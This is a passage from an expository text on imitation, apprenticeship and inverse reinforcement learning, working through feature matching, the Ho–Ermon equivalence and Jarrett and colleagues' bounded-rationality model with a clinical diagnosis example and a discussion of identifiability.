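Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for less. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s,u) = w \cdot f(s,u)$, with unknown weights $w$ of length at most 1. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the feature expectations of a policy, meaning the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average. The policy's return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so its return differs from the demonstrator's by

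$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_{\text{demo}}| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_{\text{demo}}\| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_{\text{demo}}\|$$

A policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's therefore earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. Nobody has to find the true weights. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
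2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. To use the mixture, the apprentice picks one policy at random before each episode and follows it to the end. For a given precision and discount factor, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to $k \log k$.

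A small example shows how far the result can be from a copy. A driver has three routes to work, which score as follows for speed and scenery:

| Route | Speed | Scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0 |
| Coast road | 0 | 1 |
| Valley road | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She takes the valley road every day. Suppose the algorithm starts with the motorway. The weights that most favour the valley road over the motorway are about −0.71 for speed and 0.71 for scenery. The coast road is the best route under those weights, so the algorithm adds it to the collection. No weights can now make the valley road better than both other routes, because its value is always the average of theirs. The margin is zero, so the algorithm stops, and each morning the apprentice picks the motorway or the coast road at random, with equal probability.

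This is a perfect result by the standard of apprenticeship. If speed has weight 0.6 and scenery 0.2, the driver earns a reward of 0.4 a day, and the apprentice earns 0.6 on half its days and 0.2 on the other half, which also averages 0.4. The averages match under any other weights too. Yet the apprentice never takes the driver's route. One trip would have been enough for a behavioural clone to copy her route, and distribution matching would also tell the two apart, because they spend their time on different roads.

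The guarantee fails if the weighted sum leaves out something the driver cares about. Suppose she wants some speed and some scenery on every trip, so that her reward is the lower of the two scores. She then gets a reward of 0.5 a day, and the apprentice gets zero. No weighted sum of the two features can represent this preference. The valley road is a best choice only when speed and scenery have equal weights, and then all three routes tie. Ho and Ermon explain that apprenticeship learning has to encode the demonstrator's behaviour as a reward from the chosen class. If no reward in that class explains the behaviour well, the resulting policy need not resemble it.

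Rawat and Rust describe a comparable case from motor racing. In a 2021 study by Remonda and colleagues, agents trained on a hand-designed reward for lap time drove as fast as humans but controlled the car in fundamentally different ways.

The demonstrator's mistakes raise another question. If she is a poor driver, an apprentice that matches her feature expectations will get the same mediocre results. Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to do better when the investigator knows that more of every feature is good. They restrict the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, then treat the problem as a game. The apprentice picks a policy to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator, and an opponent picks the weights to minimise it:

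$$v = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{w}\; \big(w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_{\text{demo}}\big)$$

The value $v$ cannot be negative, since the apprentice could always do what the demonstrator does. Syed and Schapire's algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of the features on which the apprentice lags furthest behind the demonstrator. Within a chosen error, the apprentice's final return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v$. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with $k$.

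Suppose a new bridge opens, with a score of 0.7 for speed and 0.6 for scenery, and the driver stays on the valley road out of habit. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, started from the motorway, still ends with the coin toss and does not use the bridge. Syed and Schapire's solution takes the bridge ten days in eleven and the coast road on the eleventh, which averages about 0.64 for each feature. The apprentice then scores 0.14 a day more than the driver, whatever her weights. This gain comes from the prior knowledge that speed and scenery are both good, and the apprentice learns nothing about why she avoids the bridge.

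Ho and Ermon write both algorithms, in terms of costs, as versions of one problem. In terms of rewards it is

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big(r \cdot \rho_{\text{demo}} - r \cdot \rho_\pi\big)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of rewards that the investigator allows. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the weighted sums with weights of length at most 1, the solution is feature matching. Syed and Schapire's restriction gives their game. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function of state and action, the apprentice can bring the gap to zero only by having the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and hence its policy. Apprenticeship therefore approaches imitation as the class of rewards grows. Small classes also have a practical advantage. They let Ho and colleagues train neural-network policies for tasks with hundreds of observed variables.

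### Two pairings with one projection

Jarrett and colleagues place imitation and apprenticeship learning in their framework with a table showing which aspects of an agent each kind of method can represent. Behavioural cloning and distribution matching fit the policy directly, so they don't represent the agent's purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual route to apprenticeship, adds a reward, and some versions add random actions, mistaken beliefs about how the world works, or a cost for making precise decisions. Of the methods in the table, only Jarrett and colleagues' own model of bounded rationality also covers an agent's uncertainty about its environment, the cost of departing from neutral knowledge, and the cost of revising beliefs. For pure apprenticeship, they suggest a perfectly optimal planner and an inverse planner that uses distribution matching.

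Proposition 6 of *Inverse Decision Modeling* restates Ho and Ermon's central result in terms of planners and inverse planners. It states that two methods produce the same behaviour projection. The first method fits a reward. Its planner is a maximum-entropy learner, which seeks a high return plus a bonus $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for randomness, and its inverse planner is maximum margin with a regulariser $\zeta$ on the reward. The second method uses distribution matching to fit the weights of a neural network that maps states to actions.

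The proof rests on exchanging a minimum and a maximum. The first investigator solves

$$\min_r \Big\{ \max_\pi \big[\, r\cdot\rho_\pi + \mathcal{H}(\pi) \,\big] - r\cdot\rho_{\text{demo}} + \zeta(r) \Big\}$$

With the order exchanged, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \max_r \big[\, r\cdot(\rho_{\text{demo}}-\rho_\pi) - \zeta(r) \,\big] \Big\}$$

The inner maximum depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. It is the convex conjugate of $\zeta$, written $\zeta^*(\rho_{\text{demo}}-\rho_\pi)$. The full problem is therefore to find a policy with high entropy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, with closeness measured by $\zeta^*$. The second investigator solves this same problem, which contains no reward.

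Jarrett and colleagues print the proposition without a proof or a list of conditions, but Ho and Ermon's version assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, and an agent that sees the state. The search must cover every reward function of state and action, and $\zeta$ must be convex on that whole space. The search can be limited to a convex class of rewards by setting $\zeta$ to infinity outside it. Under these conditions the objective is convex in the reward and strictly concave in the occupancy measure, which permits the exchange and guarantees a single best policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which extends imitation to several interacting agents, also makes the exchange only for an unrestricted class of rewards. Jarrett and colleagues' version also requires a network that can represent any policy and a search that finds the true optimum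 in both pairings, requirements that real networks and training runs meet only approximately.

A single choice between two actions is enough to check the result. Suppose the demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time. If $\zeta$ is constant, the first investigator finds a reward gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and her planner also picks the better action 90% of the time. The second investigator matches the 90% directly. If $\zeta$ is instead half the sum of the squared rewards, the reward gap shrinks to 0.54 and the planner picks the better action 63% of the time. The second investigator now minimises $(0.9-p)^2 - \mathcal{H}(p)$ over the probability $p$ of the better action and also gets 63%, so the two projections agree, though with this regulariser neither is close to the demonstrator.

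Jarrett and colleagues conclude that the two inverse decision models are identical, because the definition counts only the projected behaviour. The parameters differ, however, since the first investigator can report a reward and the second has a list of network weights. Someone who wants a robot to do a task can choose whichever is more convenient. A clinician's supervisor could at least discuss a reward, but she would learn nothing from the network weights.

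### What a copy cannot predict

Ames and Bell behave identically, so a perfect clone of one would also be a perfect clone of the other. We couldn't tell from the clone that their early stopping was a mistake, let alone what caused it.

The omission matters when conditions change. Suppose the hospital buys a test that is right 97% of the time and tells everyone so. For the ideal agent, diagnosing after one result is now worth 8.62 and testing again 8.31, so it stops after one. Ames would do the same once she believed the new figure, and so would Bell, with her lower penalty. The clone, fitted to the old charts, would keep ordering a second test, because the charts contain results and actions but no information about accuracy. An investigator who had modelled Ames's belief about the test's accuracy could change that belief in the model and predict her new rule.

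Economists face this problem whenever a government plans an unprecedented reform. Rawat and Rust compare imitation learning to what economists call reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences. Such models can predict the effect of a tax change if past rates varied enough. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, but the rate had hardly varied, so the data showed almost nothing about how Danes would behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose study Rawat and Rust report, estimated what Danish consumers want from a car, using a model of how people own and trade cars under the existing tax. They then solved the model for other tax rates and found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.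 They could not have used a reduced-form model to work out who would be better off, because such a model contains no preferences.

The Danish result is a simulation, and its accuracy depends on the preferences used in it. Rawat and Rust stress that such forecasts rest on assumptions that are hard to verify, and that a model with the wrong preferences can fail in a new environment just as a clone does. They also cite some direct evidence for the approach. Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026) each estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. That is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour, and a pure clone cannot attempt it.

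### When performance is enough

Apprenticeship learning infers a reward from the actions, but usually in order to perform the task well. Jarrett and colleagues describe this reward as a mathematical intermediary. It can lead to good performance even if it misrepresents what the person wants. For instance, it may represent a bias such as Ames's as a preference. In Jarrett and colleagues' simulation, the inferred rewards for two agents with different biases were nearly the same.

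The recovered reward may also reflect features of the environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by Ho and Ermon's adversarial method failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs. Fu and colleagues' own method tries to separate the reward from the effects of the original body, and the robot learned to crawl using the reward that this method recovered. Their proof that the separation works requires a deterministic environment and a reward that depends only on the state, conditions that economic applications rarely meet.

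A learned reward function can be useful for many purposes without explaining why people act as they do. In their survey, Rawat and Rust describe a system by Barnes and colleagues (2024) that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its reward function has 360 million parameters and reflects trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who asks for directions wants a good route and hardly cares whether any of the parameters corresponds to a traveller's dislike of hills. A town planner who wanted to know why cyclists avoid a certain road would need a different model. Liang and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey, tried to recover preferences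 from a deep choice model by training a simple one to reproduce its choice probabilities, then reading the preferences off the simple model's few parameters.

### Is accurate prediction a kind of understanding?

Psychologists recently had this argument over Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues (2025) presented in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. Centaur is a behavioural clone of about 60,000 people, made by further training a large language model on more than 10 million choices they made in 160 psychological experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the models psychologists had built for that kind of task.

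Bowers and colleagues (2025) replied in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* that this accuracy does not make Centaur an account of the human mind. They found, for example, that it could recall hundreds of digits in a memory task where people usually manage about seven. This resembles the clone's failure with the new test. Centaur lacked such human limits because accuracy on familiar kinds of experiment had not required them.

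The criticism is a convincing argument against treating Centaur's accuracy as an explanation, but accurate predictions can still help someone find one. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple, readable model did not, then revised the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Jarrett and colleagues similarly advise investigators to check that an interpretable model does not predict actions much worse than a black box fitted to the same data. If it does, its parameters describe somebody other than the demonstrator. Accurate prediction is necessary for the kind of understanding they want, but the case of Ames and Bell shows that it is not sufficient.

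| | Imitation | Apprenticeship | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investigator fits | A policy | A reward or a set of feature weights, and a policy that does well under it | Meaningful parameters of a planner, with a normative standard held fixed |
| What counts as success | The same actions in the same situations | A return at least as high as the demonstrator's | A faithful projection that people can reason about |
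| What happens to a demonstrator's error | The copy repeats it without marking it as an error | The apprentice may keep its cost, avoid it, or mistake it for a preference | It appears as a parameter value, such as an exaggerated belief in a test |
| What carries over to new conditions | Little beyond what the record covers | The reward, if it has not absorbed the old environment | The parameters that the change leaves alone, if the planner and the fixed standard are right |

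## How does a fitted model of bounded rationality work?

Jarrett and colleagues demonstrated their method by building a planner for an agent that pursues a known reward with limited mental resources. They call this planning "bounded rational control" and fitting it to behaviour "inverse bounded rational control". The investigator fixes the reward, the discount factor and a set of defaults, then estimates one or more of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$. Each is a penalty, in units of reward, for departing from one of the defaults.

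### The three costs

The first default is a habitual way of acting, such as a clinical guideline, which gives each action a probability $\tilde\pi(u)$. Decision complexity measures how far the agent's policy departs from this habit, on average over the beliefs $z$ that it comes to hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) used the same penalty in an earlier planner, in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. They describe $\tilde\pi$ as the agent's strategy before it deliberates and $\pi$ as its strategy afterwards. If the agent has little capacity for deliberation, $\pi$ has to stay close to $\tilde\pi$.

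Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default is a coin toss. If $\alpha = 0.5$, picking the better action every time incurs a penalty of $\alpha \log 2$, or 0.35, and leaves a net reward of 0.65. The agent does best by picking it 88% of the time, which reduces the penalty to 0.16 and leaves 0.72. If $\alpha = 10$, the penalty for always picking the better action would be 6.9, far more than the action is worth, so the agent does best by picking it about 52% of the time.

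Jarrett's group call $1/\alpha$ the agent's flexibility, meaning how readily it leaves its default. How an agent's behaviour looks to an observer also depends on what that default is. If the default is a coin toss, a very flexible agent with $\alpha = 0.001$ picks the better action practically every time and looks entirely predictable, while an inflexible agent with $\alpha = 10$ looks erratic because it stays close to the random default. If a guideline instead makes the worse action the default 95% of the time, the agent with $\alpha = 10$ departs from the guideline in about 5.5% of cases and looks rigid, while an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ departs in 28%.

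The second default concerns how the world works. Let $m$ be a world model, which specifies how a patient's condition changes and how often each test result occurs in each condition. The agent doesn't know which model is right, and its neutral knowledge gives each one a probability $\tilde\sigma(m)$. When it considers an action $u$, however, it may rely on different probabilities, $\sigma(m \mid z,u)$. Specification complexity measures the difference:

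$$\mathbb{E}_{z,u}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma(\cdot \mid z,u)\,\|\,\tilde\sigma)\big]$$

If $\beta$ is positive, the agent leans towards models in which its action turns out well, and the cost limits how far it leans. If $\beta$ is negative, it leans towards models in which the action turns out badly. Suppose two models are equally likely on neutral knowledge, and an action is worth 1 under the rosier model and 0 under the other:

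| $\beta$ | Agent | Weight on the rosier model | Value the agent gives the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Optimistic | 69% | 0.60 |
| 1000 | Neutral | 50% | 0.50 |
| −0.75 | Pessimistic | 21% | 0.34 |

The $\beta$ scale is awkward to read because a neutral agent has a very large $\beta$ of either sign, while extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both have a $\beta$ close to zero. The reciprocal $1/\beta$ measures optimism and is easier to read, since it falls from positive for optimists, through zero for neutral agents, to negative for pessimists. It is 0.8, 0.001 and −1.33 for the three agents in the table. The 2016 paper uses the symbols $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for what are $1/\alpha$ and $1/\beta$ here, so a reader comparing the two papers has to invert the numbers.

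Grau-Moya and colleagues give reasons why a designer might want an agent to be pessimistic or optimistic. A pessimistic agent avoids places where it doesn't know what would happen, which may save it from disaster, while an optimistic agent has a motive to explore. They designed their planner to make good decisions with an unreliable model. Jarrett and colleagues use similar mathematics to describe people who make imperfect decisions.

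The third default is a distribution $\tilde q(z')$ over the beliefs the agent is accustomed to holding next. If $q_m(z' \mid z,u)$ is the distribution of its next belief under model $m$, recognition complexity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,u,m}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_m(\cdot \mid z,u)\,\|\,\tilde q)\big]$$

This measures how surprising the agent's successive beliefs are. The reciprocal $1/\eta$ measures adaptivity. An agent with $\eta$ close to zero incurs almost no penalty for revising its beliefs, and one with a large positive $\eta$ incurs a heavy penalty whenever its beliefs change in an unfamiliar way. A negative $\eta$ would describe an agent that likes surprise.

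Putting the costs together, the agent maximises

$$\text{expected return} - \alpha \times \text{decision} - \beta \times \text{specification} - \eta \times \text{recognition complexity}$$

except that with a negative $\beta$ it chooses $\sigma$ to make this total as small as possible. The derivation starts from fixed limits on the three complexities. The weights then enter as Lagrange multipliers, so $\alpha$ can also be read as the extra reward the agent could gain from slightly more capacity for decisions.

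Other researchers model limits on how an agent gathers information. Rawat and Rust describe work on rational inattention, in which learning about the state has an information cost and the investigator recovers that cost and the reward together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends this approach to agents who decide when to stop collecting evidence. One of its examples, sequential hypothesis testing, has the same form as the diagnosis task. In the 2021 model, however, each test has a known cost of 1, and the unknown costs come from deciding what to do and interpreting the results.

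### Solving the three layers

A planner needs a way to compute behaviour from these prices. For an ideal agent, Bellman's equation takes the value of the best action. Theorem 4 of *Inverse Decision Modeling* replaces it with a recursion in three layers, one for each cost:

$$V(z) = \alpha \log \sum_u \tilde\pi(u)\, e^{Q(z,u)/\alpha}$$

$$Q(z,u) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim z}[r(s,u)] + \beta \log \sum_m \tilde\sigma(m)\, e^{K(z,u,m)/\beta}$$

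$$K(z,u,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma V(z') - \eta \log \frac{q_m(z' \mid z,u)}{\tilde q(z')}\right]$$

The equations are easiest to read from the bottom up. In the last line, $K$ is the value of what follows if the agent takes action $u$ and model $m$ is right, minus a penalty for revising its belief. $Q$ combines these values across the models, with weights that reflect the agent's optimism or pessimism, and adds the immediate reward. $V$ combines the values of the actions into one value for the belief. The first two lines both combine values with a soft maximum. As $\alpha$ approaches zero from above, $V$ approaches the value of the best action, and as $\alpha$ grows, $V$ approaches the average value under the default. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a default that chooses each half the time, $V$ is 0.72 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 10$.

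$V$ appears on both sides of the recursion, through $K$, so the investigator starts with a guess and applies the three lines repeatedly until the values stop changing. According to the theorem, there is exactly one solution. Theorem 5 then gives the two distributions that the agent uses:

$$\pi^*(u \mid z) = \frac{\tilde\pi(u)\,e^{Q(z,u)/\alpha}}{\sum_{u'} \tilde\pi(u')\,e^{Q(z,u')/\alpha}} \qquad \sigma^*(m \mid z,u) = \frac{\tilde\sigma(m)\,e^{K(z,u,m)/\beta}}{\sum_{m'} \tilde\sigma(m')\,e^{K(z,u,m')/\beta}}$$

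The decision policy and the weights $\sigma^*$ over models each multiply a default probability by a factor that grows with value. The recognition policy is a mixture of the Bayesian updates under those models, weighted by $\sigma^*$.

### What each price does to a diagnosis

In the diagnosis task, the ideal agent tests until one answer leads by three. Suppose an agent knows that the test is 70% accurate and has a uniform default over its three actions, which are to test, to diagnose illness and to diagnose health. Committing to one action costs $\alpha \log 3$, or 0.55 if $\alpha = 0.5$. If the agent orders another test it will soon face another decision and pay again. The decision cost therefore gives it a reason to finish early, besides making its choices noisier. Solving the recursion with no other costs gives these probabilities:

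| $\alpha$ | Tests again at a lead of two | Diagnoses before any test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 77% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 23% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 32% | 58% |

An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ usually stops at a lead of two even though it has correct beliefs and the right penalty for errors. At a lead of three it diagnoses 97% of the time. The agent with $\alpha = 10$ is so close to its random default that it diagnoses more than half of its patients without any evidence.

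Optimism changes how accurate the agent takes the test to be. Suppose the agent's neutral knowledge gives equal weight to accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and it can order one test for a new patient before it has to diagnose. A more accurate test makes a correct diagnosis more likely, so testing is worth most under the 80% model. An agent with $\beta = 1.25$ puts 97% of its weight on that model. After a positive result, it almost always moves to a belief of 0.80 that the patient is ill, compared with 0.70 under the 70% model. It behaves much like Ames, the clinician who overrates the test. A pessimist with $\beta = -0.75$ puts more than 99% of its weight on the 60% model and learns much less from the same result.

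Unlike an ordinary factual error, this optimism depends on what is at stake. If the agent is already 99% sure that the patient is ill, no result of a single test would change its diagnosis. The three accuracies then lead to the same expected reward, so the agent again gives each a third of its weight. Ames, by contrast, thinks the test is 80% accurate whatever she has to gain from it. A low $\beta$ therefore describes something closer to wishful thinking than to a clinician simply overrating the test.

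Penalizing belief revision can also make the agent stop early, through a different mechanism. To simplify the arithmetic, assume again that the test's accuracy is known, and that the agent expects its two possible next beliefs to be equally likely. At a lead of zero they are, so the recognition cost is zero. The next result has a 58% chance of supporting the diagnosis the agent favours at a lead of one, and a 64% chance at a lead of two. These splits are further from even, so with $\eta = 75$ the recognition cost rises to 0.96 and then 2.89. At a lead of two, another test is then worth −0.30 to the agent, compared with 2.86 for diagnosing immediately, so it stops.

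This agent updates its beliefs correctly at every step, using Bayes' rule, but stops collecting evidence early. Jarrett and colleagues connect the adaptivity parameter with base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, but those labels usually describe faults in how people judge evidence. They also explain their simulated non-adaptive agent by a lower threshold for stopping, which fits the mathematics better. They more aptly link $\alpha$ to what psychologists call behavioural consistency and $\beta$ to overreaction and underreaction.

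### Familiar agents as special cases

Many agents from earlier research are special cases of this planner. In the table below, "neutral" means that $\beta$ is so large that the agent doesn't lean towards any model. An agent that is certain of its world model behaves the same way.

| Agent | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Default actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Approaches infinity | Neutral | Approaches 0 | Uniform |
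| Optimal | Approaches 0 | Neutral | Approaches 0 | Irrelevant |
| Maximum entropy | Any positive value | Neutral | Approaches 0 | Uniform |
| Regularised towards a habit | Any positive value | Neutral | Approaches 0 | Any |
| Minimum information | 1 | Neutral | 1 | Any |
| Robust | Approaches 0 | Negative | Approaches 0 | Irrelevant |

The random and optimal agents can see the state fully or partially. Earlier work defined the other four for agents that see the full state. Grau-Moya and colleagues combined decision and specification costs in one planner, also for fully visible states, and proved that their version of the recursion converges. Its limiting cases include a Bayesian planner, which averages over its world models without leaning towards better or worse ones, and a robust planner, which considers only the worst case. The 2021 model adds hidden states and the cost of revising beliefs.

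*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that most algorithms for inferring rewards assume the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal under a maximum-entropy objective. All three fit the 2021 scheme, but the Boltzmann-rational agent fits less neatly because it values its actions as if it would act perfectly from then on, and adds noise only when it chooses. An agent with a decision cost also accounts for the cost of its later decisions. At a lead of two, with the noise set at 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational clinician orders another test 68% of the time, compared with 23% for a clinician with a decision cost. An investigator who assumed the wrong model would misjudge how noisy the clinician was.

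The maximum-entropy agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, while the agent in Theorem 4 incurs a penalty for departing from a uniform default. With three actions, the two objectives differ by a constant, $\alpha \log 3$, at every decision. The constant doesn't affect behaviour if the number of decisions is fixed, or if the bonus formally continues after the diagnosis. If the bonus ends with the diagnosis, each further test gives the agent a chance to receive more of it, and the maximum-entropy clinician with $\alpha = 0.5$ tests again 73% of the time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a psychological argument for the maximum-entropy objective, suggesting that a boundedly rational agent will tend to avoid strategies that fail badly after a small mistake, even when an optimal agent would use them.

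### Fitting the prices to charts

To run the planner backwards, the investigator needs to know how probable a set of charts is under each combination of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$. For a candidate combination, she solves the recursion and obtains the two policies. She then replays every chart, using the recognition policy to update the agent's belief $z_t$ after each result, and looks up the probability of the action that the agent took. The log-likelihood of a chart is, up to a term that is the same for every candidate,

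$$\sum_t \log \pi^*(u_t \mid z_t)$$

For the chart "test, positive, test, positive, diagnose ill", if the clinician knows the test's accuracy and the only penalty is on decisions, the sum is about −0.26 when $\alpha = 0.5$. It is −2.3 when $\alpha = 10$, because such a clinician would probably have diagnosed the patient earlier. It is about −375 when $\alpha = 0.001$, because a nearly perfect optimiser would almost never stop testing when positives lead by two. This one chart is enough to rule out $\alpha = 0.001$, provided that the rest of the model is right.

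If the belief update itself were random, the investigator would have to consider every path the belief could have taken. Jarrett and colleagues note that such cases call for expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden beliefs and refitting the parameters.

They use Markov chain Monte Carlo rather than searching for the single best-fitting combination. This method samples from each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability, that is, its probability given the charts. It gives a distribution for each parameter, which shows how tightly the charts constrain it. Their sampler works with the logarithms of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$, which is convenient for values that range from 0.00001 to more than 1,000. But only positive numbers have logarithms, so a search in $\log\beta$ can find optimists and neutral agents but not pessimists,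 whose $\beta$ is negative, unless it handles the sign separately.

### Recovering known settings

The experimenters first checked whether the method could recover settings they had chosen themselves. They simulated agents on the diagnosis task, generated 1,000 trajectories to learn from, and compared the estimates with the true values. The agents did not know how accurate the diagnostic test was. Their neutral knowledge covered a range of world models whose probabilities varied in steps of 10 percentage points around the truth, and the true model was the most likely. Hüyük has published the code, with separate scripts for the recovery plots and for the comparison with ordinary reward inference.

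Three of the agents were neutral and adaptive but differed in flexibility, with $\alpha$ at 0.00001, 0.5 and 10. The fitted distributions correctly identified each one. The plot spans values from 0.4 to 0.6 for the middle agent and from 9 to 11 for the inflexible one. Two more agents were used to test whether the method could estimate $\beta$ and $\eta$ together. One was optimistic and adaptive ($\beta = 1.25$, $\eta = 0.001$), and the other was neutral and non-adaptive ($\beta = 1000$, $\eta = 75$). The posterior distributions again indicated the right kind of agent.

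For the neutral agent, the plot of $\beta$ runs to 200,000, but the particular value means very little when $\beta$ is this large. In the example with two equally likely models, $\beta = 1000$ puts 50.025% of the agent's weight on the more optimistic one and $\beta = 100{,}000$ puts 50.00025% on it, a difference that no realistic number of charts could show. The method still recovers that the agent is neutral. Similarly, all values of $\alpha$ near zero give practically the same deterministic behaviour.

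### Two reasons for stopping early

A harder test also used the optimistic and non-adaptive agents, both with $\alpha = 0.5$. It was harder because both usually stop after two positive results, the optimistic agent because it overreacts and the non-adaptive agent because its threshold is low.

Jarrett and colleagues gave both sets of behaviour to a standard Bayesian method of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed perfect rationality. They were interested in the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one, which was −36 to 10, or −3.60, for both agents.

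| Agent | True ratio | Ratio inferred by reward learning | Settings used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, adaptive | −3.60 | −2.70 ± 0.31 | $\beta = 1.25$, $\eta = 0.001$ |
| Neutral, non-adaptive | −3.60 | −2.60 ± 0.29 | $\beta = 1000$, $\eta = 75$ |

Reward learning correctly showed that both agents stop too soon, but the method can only explain this as too little concern about errors. The two estimates differ by 0.10, well within their margins of error, so they don't indicate that the agents have different faults. Each estimate makes its agent look like Bell, whose penalty of 26 corresponds to a ratio of −2.60. A hospital that relied on these estimates would remind both clinicians how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, though both already give that harm its full weight.

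The bounded-rationality model separated the two simulated agents, with one posterior concentrated on optimism and the other on a high penalty for revising beliefs. It could do so because the agents choose with some randomness, and how often they make their rarer choices helps tell them apart. Ames and Bell never vary, so their charts contain no such information to distinguish them.

A simplified calculation illustrates the size of the clue. Ames, with her fixed belief in an 80% accurate test, stands in for the optimist and has a decision cost of $\alpha = 0.5$. The non-adaptive agent has the same decision cost, $\eta = 75$, and the even expectations about its next belief used earlier. Ames diagnoses after a single test in about 2 patients out of 1,000, and the non-adaptive agent in about 60. At a lead of two, Ames still orders another test 8% of the time, while the non-adaptive agent almost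 never does. Ames finds one result encouraging, but another test carries only a small penalty for her, so she nearly always waits for the second. For the other agent, further tests carry a large penalty from a lead of one onwards, and it sometimes diagnoses at that point. The difference would be easy to see in a thousand charts, although both agents usually stop at a lead of two.

All of this evidence comes from simulated agents that follow the same model the experimenters later fitted. The fit also used the correct reward. The recovery experiments therefore show that the search works and that optimism and non-adaptivity affect behaviour differently on this task, but they can't show that a real clinician's mistakes come from the three costs.

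The comparison with reward learning favoured the new model for the same reason. The agents' reward was correct, but the older method could adjust only the reward. If the charts had come from a clinician like Bell, reward learning could have given the right explanation, and the bounded-rationality model, with the penalty fixed at 36, would have misdescribed her. Jarrett and colleagues then estimated $\beta$ from records of dementia care, where they had no true value to check it against.

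## Which parts of a decision process can behaviour reveal?

Ames believes the diagnostic test is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, and she stops at a lead of two. Suppose two colleagues, Cole and Drew, also stop at two. Cole knows how accurate the test is but counts a wrong diagnosis as a loss of 27 instead of 36, which is nearly Bell's mistake. Drew has both of those figures right but is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.95. Bellman's equation gives each of them these values at a lead of two:

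| Clinician | Departure from the ideal | Value of diagnosing now | Value of testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Believes the test is 80% accurate | 7.29 | 6.82 |
| Cole | Loses 27 for a wrong diagnosis | 4.26 | 3.95 |
| Drew | Has a discount factor of 0.85 | 2.86 | 2.63 |

At lower leads all three prefer to test. Given the same patients and test results, they would produce identical charts, so no number of charts could tell them apart. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. None of the penalty, the believed accuracy and the discount factor is identifiable from these charts.

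An investigator who fixes two of the three can recover a range for the third:

| Assumed | Estimated | Values that fit the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 70%, discount factor 0.95 | Penalty for a wrong diagnosis | 10.8 to 31.9 |
| Accuracy 70%, discount factor 0.85 | Penalty for a wrong diagnosis | 15.6 to 38.9 |
| Accuracy 80%, discount factor 0.95 | Penalty for a wrong diagnosis | 8.8 to 49.2 |
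| Penalty 36, accuracy 70% | Discount factor | Anything up to 0.898 |
| Penalty 36, discount factor 0.95 | Believed accuracy | 74.4% to 96.1%, or 52.8% to 57.6% |

The first three rows estimate the same quantity from the same charts. Under the assumptions in the first row, the penalty cannot be 36 and the clinician takes mistakes too lightly, but under those in the second or third row, the penalty could be 36 and nothing is wrong with her attitude to mistakes.

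The last row has a second range because a clinician who thinks the test is nearly worthless also stops at two. She expects too little from another result to justify repeating the test. So even with the reward and the discount factor fixed, the charts can't show whether the clinician trusts the test too much or far too little.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

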